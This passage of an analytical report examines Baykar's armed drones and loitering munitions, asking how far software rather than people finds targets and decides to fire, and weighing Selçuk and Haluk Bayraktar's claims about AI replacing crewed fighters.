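Those missiles were heat-seeking and had a shorter range, so they do not contradict Baykar's more precise claim that the Kızılelma was the first unmanned fighter to destroy a jet-powered target with a beyond-visual-range missile. In February 2026 the Turkish missile maker Roketsan made a rival claim, that an Akıncı had carried out the first air-to-air interception by an armed drone, using Roketsan's Eren munition. Janes (2026) pointed out that Baykar had announced the Kızılelma's hit in November 2025.

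The Strategist expects the two programmes to diverge. Baykar says that Kızılelmas will eventually patrol and intercept by themselves in designated airspace. The Strategist suggests this may mean free-fire zones, where anything in the air is an allowable target. The software would then need to establish only that an aircraft was inside the zone, without identifying it. People would have made the harder judgement when they drew the zone's borders.

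### When the aircraft is the weapon

When a TB2 drops a bomb, the release is a single event that follows a command. A one-way drone releases nothing, so the decision to attack could lie in entering the coordinates, launching the drone, selecting an object in its camera picture or starting the dive. With a long-range drone, the last chance to call off the attack may come hours before impact.

For the basic Sivrisinek, launch is the decisive step. Sauer gives its top cruising speed as 102 km/h. At that speed, it leaves its 10 km radio range after about six minutes if there is no relay. It needs almost ten hours to reach a target 1,000 km away, so a building that was empty at a midnight launch may be full of people when the munition arrives.

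The camera version lets people decide later. Sauer writes that an AI-assisted camera guides the munition in the last phase of flight and that the munition has a "fire-and-forget" mode, in which the operator no longer has to steer. This probably means that an operator picks an object in the video and the AI tracks it and steers the munition toward it. The published descriptions do not rule out software that also suggests or selects targets.

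The K2 can use both a direct radio link and a satellite link, according to Army Recognition, so a person could in principle stay in contact with it for its whole route. But Baykar promotes the K2 for places where an enemy is jamming satellite positioning, and that enemy may well jam the data links too. Baykar did not say in its account of the April 2026 demonstration whether a K2 that lost contact would continue its attack, circle or turn back.

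In that account, Baykar claimed both "automatic strike" and target detection. The dives on preset coordinates could justify the claim of automatic strike if no operator steered the drones, but they don't support the claim of target detection. A group of Sivrisineks dived first, then one K2 left the formation, dived at high speed and made a pass.

Daily Sabah's *Turkish powerhouse Baykar unveils next-generation AI-powered drones* (2026) reported that the K2 aborted its dive. It is unclear whether an operator ordered this or engineers had programmed it. An order would show that a person could still stop the drone at that point. The newspaper also went well beyond Baykar's claim about sharing detected targets, writing that Sivrisineks can make decisions together and attack "without centralized control".

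Six months later, at the Ateş Serbest exercise in October 2026, 20 Sivrisineks flew autonomously, and ten left the swarm and struck real targets, according to DonanımHaber's *Onlarca SİVRİSİNEK sürü halinde uçarak saldırı kabiliyetini sergiledi* (2026). These strikes are better evidence than the April dives that the munition can complete an attack. They would be evidence that the swarm divided up the work only if the software had chosen which ten attacked and which target each one took, but people could have fixed both before take-off. Memleket's *BAYKAR ateş serbest-2026’da müşterek harekât kabiliyetleri ile nefes kesti* (2026) lists the same capabilities in the same order as Baykar's own summary, so it does not count as separate confirmation.

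Baykar's K2 can now also attack a target and return. On 5 December 2026 Selçuk Bayraktar published footage of its first live firing, in which it dropped an AZAK E6 munition, hit the target and flew back to base, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *K2 Kamikaze İHA, kamikaze kullanımına yeni bir boyut kattı*. When the K2 is used this way, weapon release is a separate step, as it is on a TB2, and an operator who decides against an attack can bring the aircraft home. Anadolu Ajansı did not report who released the munition. Army Recognition described the K2 as "human-on-the-loop", but the label concerned formation flying, not weapon release.

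### The Kemankeş 1

The crew deliberately launches the Kemankeş 1, but the missile can then fly for about an hour and roughly 200 km with its own camera. Kasapoglu imagines a TB2 launching two of them to watch separate areas, then moving on to another target. The crew would then have three video feeds to follow and might rely more on software to point out what is worth looking at.

Kasapoglu expected people to keep a role in the first versions of the missile, but he predicted that its target detection and autonomy would be "very different" by the 2030s and 2040s. He wrote this around the time Baykar unveiled the missile in 2023, before its first launch from an Akıncı. His assessment is an informed forecast by a specialist who admires the weapon, not a report on how it behaves today.

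The evidence for each step of an attack compares as follows.

| Case | Find and identify | Track | Decide | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TB2 in combat, laser-guided weapon | Crew, by camera | Crew, perhaps with software | Probably a person; rank and location unknown | Probably the crew; which member is unknown |
| Kızılelma bombs, October 2025 | People, before the drop | Not needed for a fixed target | Presumably the test team | Ground controller |
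| Kızılelma missile, November 2025 | Onboard radar, according to Baykar; the team knew the target | Onboard radar, then the missile's seeker | Very probably a person; who is unknown | Unknown |
| MQ-28 missile, late 2025 | Super Hornet crew | Super Hornet crew | Operator on the Wedgetail | The aircraft, after permission |
| Sivrisinek dives, April 2026 | People, who supplied coordinates | Not needed | Unknown | No separate release |
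| K2 munition, December 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Kemankeş 1 | Operators or onboard software; the split is unknown | Probably onboard software | A person in the first versions, as Kasapoglu expected | Launch from the carrier aircraft; who commands it is unknown |

### The Kargu-2 and the rules on human control

In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported on the use of the Kargu-2 drone in Libya, which many news outlets presented as possibly the first time an autonomous weapon had attacked people. The Turkish company STM makes the Kargu, a portable munition with rotors that entered service in 2018, according to Al-Monitor's *Turkey’s Baykar tests K2 swarm kamikaze drones for first time* (2026). People sometimes mistakenly connect the case with Baykar, whose TB2s also fought in Libya, but a finding about the Kargu-2's software is not evidence about the TB2's.

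The Kargu also shows that the phrase "under human control" can leave unclear whether a person approves each attack. Yeni Akit's *20 KARGU'luk sürü Ateş Serbest-2026 Tatbikatı'nda hedefleri gerçek mühimmatla imha etti* (2026) reported that 20 Kargus attacked with live munitions under a single operator at the October 2026 exercise. One person could approve 20 attacks separately or approve one plan for all of them. If the drones struck over two minutes, separate approval would leave six seconds for each target.

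Federico Borsari, a drone specialist at the Center for European Policy Analysis, said in March 2026 that AI still supports the people who choose targets and does not replace them. In Rudaw's *AI still not making kill decisions in drone warfare*, he limited this to "the evidence we have" and said that a person remains "in or on the loop" when forces decide to attack or abort. Only being "in the loop" requires a person to approve each attack. Rudaw's account of his view names the United States, Israel and Russia, so it supports a general expectation about Turkey but does not establish what Turkish forces do.

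Baykar's releases on the Kızılelma's firings do not cite any Turkish law or military order that requires a person to approve an attack, and neither do The War Zone or The Strategist in their analyses. It is therefore unclear whether the controller who released the bombs in October 2025 was following a binding rule or only the normal caution of a test range. That caution no longer applies in the same way now that the Turkish forces have their own Kızılelmas.

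## What Selçuk Bayraktar says about AI in air warfare, and how others judge it

When Baykar describes its weapons tests, it rarely says who gave permission to fire, and its chairman, Selçuk Bayraktar, adds little about this in his speeches and interviews. He often talks about AI, but usually about how it will affect air forces, engineers or national independence.

### From a "revolution" to 100 fighters a year

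Bayraktar promised "a revolution in warfare" when he announced the Kızılelma in spring 2022. The New Arab's *Turkey's Bayraktar Kizilelma* (2022) quotes two Turkish commentators on what he might have meant. Yusuf Akbaba, a defence industry specialist, expected cheap unmanned fighters to reach countries that cannot afford Western jets. The journalist Muhammed Unalmis expected "zero human loss warfare", though only the side flying unmanned fighters could avoid losses this way.

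Bayraktar came closest to stating a limit on 23 August 2023, when he told the Demirören News Agency at a rocket competition that Baykar was researching AI to make flying safer and to help aircraft understand their surroundings. The work was "not intended to completely replace humans, especially on armed platforms", according to Daily Sabah's *Baykar CTO highlights role of AI in unmanned technologies* (2023). He was describing the purpose of research under way at the time, and he made no promise about later products and did not mention the decision to fire.

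In October 2024, at the Teknofest technology festival in Adana, Bayraktar compared AI with nuclear energy, which could light the planet but was first used in atomic bombs. He called it "unacceptable for AI to be used to kill swaddling babies", as TRT World's *AI's potential misused to destroy civilians, warns Türkiye's TEKNOFEST head* reported, and condemned the killing of civilians in Gaza.

At the Türkiye Artificial Intelligence Summit in June 2026, Bayraktar spoke about dependence on foreign technology companies. He said letting them gather all human data on central servers amounted to a silent coup against national sovereignty. According to TRT World's *Baykar chief warns of threat posed by AI-driven tech monopolists*, his remedy was open-source software that others can inspect. DHA's *Bayraktar* quotes him warning of an invasion by machines and by "machine people", who know no faith,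 love, mercy or freedom.

A few weeks later, at the start of July, he told visiting Turkish and NATO parliamentarians that the Kızılelma was like the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. He said it could do everything a crewed fighter can do and more, because it lacks "the human element", and called it a robot and a "monster", according to Haber7's *Muharebe havacılığında devrim! Bayraktar* (2026). He also rejected the message of the latest *Top Gun* film, that human strength will defeat the machine, saying "The machine does it now" in the version printed in Sigmalive's *Μπαϊρακτάρ* (2026).

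Early in December 2026, Turkish media reported a speech Bayraktar gave at a TUSAŞ engineering conference. Güneş's *Selçuk Bayraktar KIZILELMA üretim hedefini duyurdu* (2026) says he set a target of 100 Kızılelmas a year and said Akıncı production had reached 60 a year. He also said Baykar planned to build 10,000 to 50,000 small, cheap "kamikaze" drones a year. The company had delivered its first three Kızılelmas only two weeks earlier. Experts consulted for TRT Haber's *Türkiye’nin yeni 'kızılelması'* thought the target very demanding but possible.

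In the same speech, he compared AI with the printing press and told young engineers their work must have a moral basis. He also said Baykar could carry out 20 different tests in a day. If so, the company publicises only a tiny fraction of its tests.

A limited search of news coverage found no statement by Bayraktar after August 2023 on who should decide to fire. He may have made one, but his 2023 remark is the best available evidence of his view.

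### What his brother, his company and the president have said

In 2021 President Erdoğan, Selçuk Bayraktar's father-in-law, told his party's members of parliament that Turkey aimed to be among the first countries with UCAVs "controlled completely by artificial intelligence", according to *We aim to be one of the first countries to possess UCAVs*, from Turkey's Directorate of Communications. He did not explain whether "controlled" included the weapons. Taken literally, his aim goes further than Selçuk's assurance two years later, but it was a political goal and not a description of anything Baykar had built.

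Haluk Bayraktar, Selçuk's brother and Baykar's chief executive, expects the world to move from single aircraft to "intelligent, networked swarms" within ten years. He said in Ukrinform's *Our relationship with Ukraine goes well beyond a simple trade agreement* (2025) that Baykar's role is to design the AI that will be their "brain". He thinks that within 20 years machines could become teammates that think and debate with people.

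He also told the Atlantic Council that AI on the Kızılelma would "assist with delegation of command". He might have meant only that software would help operators divide up the work, or that a commander would hand some decisions to software, which would change who makes decisions in combat.

In December 2025, after two Kızılelmas flew in formation, Baykar predicted that Kızılelma fleets would perform "patrol and interception missions" autonomously. It added that several aircraft could carry out a mission "under a single leader's command", but did not specify whether the leader would be a person or another aircraft.

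### Does the 2023 assurance still hold?

The forecast and the assurance are compatible if the aircraft carry out nearly every step autonomously and a human stays in the loop to set the mission and approve each attack. An officer would choose the area to patrol. The Kızılelmas would fly there, find an intruder by radar and move into position without an operator steering them. The software would then send its findings to a person, who would allow or refuse the shot.

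"Interception" also does not have to involve shooting. In peacetime, fighters usually intercept an aircraft to identify it and, if necessary, escort it away. An unmanned jet could do that with its weapons locked.

The two statements conflict if the Kızılelma would also decide when to fire. The Strategist interprets Baykar's forecast this way. It writes that the company wants the aircraft to decide for themselves what to do, "including launching missiles", and suggests that "designated airspace" may mean free-fire zones.

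The Strategist's reading goes further than Baykar's text. The company wrote of missions "traditionally conducted by manned fighter aircraft to secure designated airspace". The designated airspace here is the area that a patrol protects, as crewed fighters already do. Baykar does not say in that sentence that the drones are allowed to fire at whatever enters. The suggestion is a reasonable guess about where the technology may lead, but weak evidence of what Baykar intends.

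Michael Carey, who heads the American Society for AI, is one advocate of such zones. In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), he argues that the war in Ukraine has made it unworkable for a person to approve every attack. The operator needs a radio link, time to decide and attention to spare, and jamming near the front often cuts the link before the drone reaches its target. Carey proposes that commanders decide in advance what kinds of target a weapon may attack, where and for how long. The weapon would carry these limits on board and switch to its most restrictive mode when the time ran out or it crossed a boundary.

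Carey's scheme works best where an area is known to contain no civilians and will stay that way. That is harder to guarantee in the air than on empty ground. An airliner at 900 km/h covers 15 km a minute, so one that has strayed off course could cross a 60 km wide zone in four minutes, even if the zone was clear of civilians when it was drawn an hour earlier.

Selçuk Bayraktar's assurance would still be literally true under such a scheme, because the people who draw the zones would not have been "completely" replaced. It would do little to reassure anyone who took it to mean that a person looks at each target. The rest of his answer supports that reading, since he said the research was mainly about flight safety and perception. But he was describing Baykar's work in 2023, and the company has since forecast something more ambitious.

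What a Kızılelma does when it loses contact with its operator would show more clearly than any speech whether a person or the software decides to attack. A person keeps the decision if the aircraft holds fire, but if it may continue an attack, the software decides when mistakes are hardest to correct. The December 2025 forecast does not cover this case.

### Will drones replace crewed fighters?

Selçuk Bayraktar told the parliamentarians that unmanned aircraft would replace all of the world's roughly 15,000 fighters, "probably within 30 years", as Anadolu Ajansı's *Baykar Yönetim Kurulu Başkanı Selçuk Bayraktar, NATO parlamenterlerine KIZILELMA'yı anlattı* reported. Haluk puts the number of fighters at about 13,000 and also expects unmanned systems to take over eventually. He thinks it may take three to five drones to replace each crewed fighter, and he admitted to the Atlantic Council that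 "one cannot prove that point just yet".

The brothers' first argument is about cost. Selçuk calls the human the most expensive part of a fighter, because it can take ten years to train a combat pilot. He says that software needs no such training and that a company can copy an improvement to every aircraft almost at once. Haluk points out that carrier pilots must also keep flying to stay qualified, while a drone needs no practice to retain its ability to land.

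They also argue that a commander can send an unmanned jet on a mission too dangerous for a pilot. "Because it is a robot aircraft, its loss is not so significant," Selçuk said while Baykar was preparing the Kızılelma's first flight, according to Ukrinform's *Bayraktar powered by Ukrainian engine to be more efficient than fifth-generation fighters*. He blamed the slow pace of change on the money countries had already put into fifth-generation fighters, the stealthy type that includes the American F-35.

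Some of their figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Haluk compared the TB2's operating cost of several hundred dollars an hour with at least $20,000 for an F-16, but the TB2 is a slow propeller aircraft that cannot do an F-16's job. It would be more useful to compare the F-16 with the Kızılelma, which is a jet, but he gave no hourly cost for it. If an air force needs five drones to replace one fighter, as his own ratio implies, the drones save money only if each costs less than a fifth as much as the fighter over its lifetime, including the cost of drones shot down.

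Selçuk's claim about training has a similar weakness. He said that 90 per cent of jet flights are for training, so an air force with ten aircraft has only one left to fight with. But pilots train in peacetime, and all ten aircraft could be available in a war. The figure does show how much flying it takes to keep pilots ready, which burns fuel and wears out aircraft. Unmanned aircraft should reduce that, though operators and ground crews still need practice, and engineers must test each new version of the software. Aircraft running the same software also share its faults, so an enemy who finds a way to fool one may be able to fool them all.

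The most serious doubt is about communications. A pilot on board can keep fighting when jamming cuts off a crewed fighter, but an unmanned fighter must either keep its link or act on its own. This ties the dispute over crewed fighters to the one over human approval, because the better the Kızılelma can fight through jamming without its operators, the less those operators can control what it attacks.

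It is also unknown how well the Kızılelma would survive against a capable enemy. The TB2's record gives reason for doubt, although the Kızılelma is much faster and Baykar designed it to be hard to detect. Haluk's interviewer from Ukrinform noted in October 2025 that Ukraine had resumed TB2 operations over Crimea and the Kherson region only after suppressing Russian air defences. Losing cheap aircraft can be acceptable, but only if enough of them get through to complete the mission.

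The comparison with Kasparov makes the machine's victory look more certain than it is, because chess is unusually well suited to computers. Both players see the whole board, the rules never change and a program can practise the exact game millions of times. In air combat, each side hides its aircraft and tries to deceive the other's sensors, and a pilot may have to judge whether a radar track is an enemy at all. The Strategist calls air combat "unpredictable and unforgiving" and warns that success in controlled tests is little evidence that a drone would be effective in it.

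Unmanned fighters could still have a large role. The Strategist predicts that they will often fly with crewed jets that act as their command posts, so crewed fighters will keep a role even as fully robotic missions become possible. Kasapoglu imagines Kızılelmas using long-range missiles to make airspace dangerous for enemy fighters. That would be valuable well before drones could take over every mission that pilots now fly. Turkey is hedging. Haluk noted that the government is also funding the Kaan, a crewed fighter.

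Thirty years looks like a short time to replace 15,000 aircraft. Replacing them one for one would take 500 new aircraft a year, five times Baykar's target for the Kızılelma. At Haluk's ratio of three to five for each aircraft, the world would need 1,500 to 2,500 a year. Other manufacturers would build most of them, and air forces may retire some fighters without replacing them. But countries keep fighters for decades, and many are still buying new ones.

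The brothers have an interest in the outcome, since Baykar invests only in drones. Their record as forecasters is mixed. Selçuk said in August 2023 that Baykar was preparing to produce the Kızılelma, and the first deliveries came more than three years later. In October 2025, Haluk correctly predicted that deliveries would begin in 2026. Selçuk fairly points out that few people foresaw what the TB2 or small FPV drones would do. That is a good reason to take his forecast seriously, but it does not make the forecast more likely to be right than the many confident predictions about new weapons that failed.

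### His criticism of military AI

At Teknofest in 2024, Selçuk Bayraktar was worried about people who use military AI successfully for terrible purposes. Critics of the technology often worry instead that a weapon will malfunction or mistake a civilian for a soldier. Better software would not prevent deliberate misuse, and could make it worse by letting an army find and attack more people with less effort.

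As the comparison with nuclear energy illustrates, a technology with enormous peaceful uses can still do its worst damage first if armed forces adopt it before anyone can restrain them. Bayraktar argued that restraints such as the United Nations and the Geneva Conventions are now failing. If he is right, a manufacturer cannot answer the moral question by pointing out that international law already forbids attacks on civilians.

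One of his examples, the pagers and radios that exploded in Lebanon in September 2024, does not fit, because he described them as everyday objects with bombs hidden inside, and hiding a bomb in an object does not require AI. TRT World also paraphrased him as calling the destruction of civilians the most significant use of AI at the time. If the paraphrase is accurate, that claim is even weaker, because hundreds of millions of people were already using AI for ordinary tasks.

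The obvious objection is that his own company sells weapons that use AI. Haluk has described the Kemankeş as an "AI-based mini cruise missile". In his speech at the June 2026 summit, Selçuk warned about the power of foreign AI companies and also presented autonomous drone swarms as an achievement of Turkey's young engineers.

Selçuk could reply that he condemned the killing of civilians and never opposed military AI in general. Haluk compares the ability to build drones with the ability to produce bullets, which he says a nation needs to defend itself. He also says that Baykar follows Turkish law, international law and "ethical principles". On this view, a country that gave up such weapons would only leave them to less scrupulous countries.

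This answers the charge of simple hypocrisy, but not Selçuk's own warning that existing rules do not stop the misuse of AI. Baykar earns most of its revenue abroad, and once a foreign army owns the aircraft, that army chooses the targets. Haluk says the Turkish government decides whether to license each export, but that check comes before the sale and cannot guarantee how the buyer will behave years later.

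Selçuk said in a June 2026 speech that countries should insist on open source when they buy critical systems from abroad. A foreign air force that buys Baykar's drones could make the same demand, and ask to see the code that recognises targets and the rules for what the aircraft does when it loses contact. TRT World's account of the speech does not mention whether he would apply the principle to weapons.
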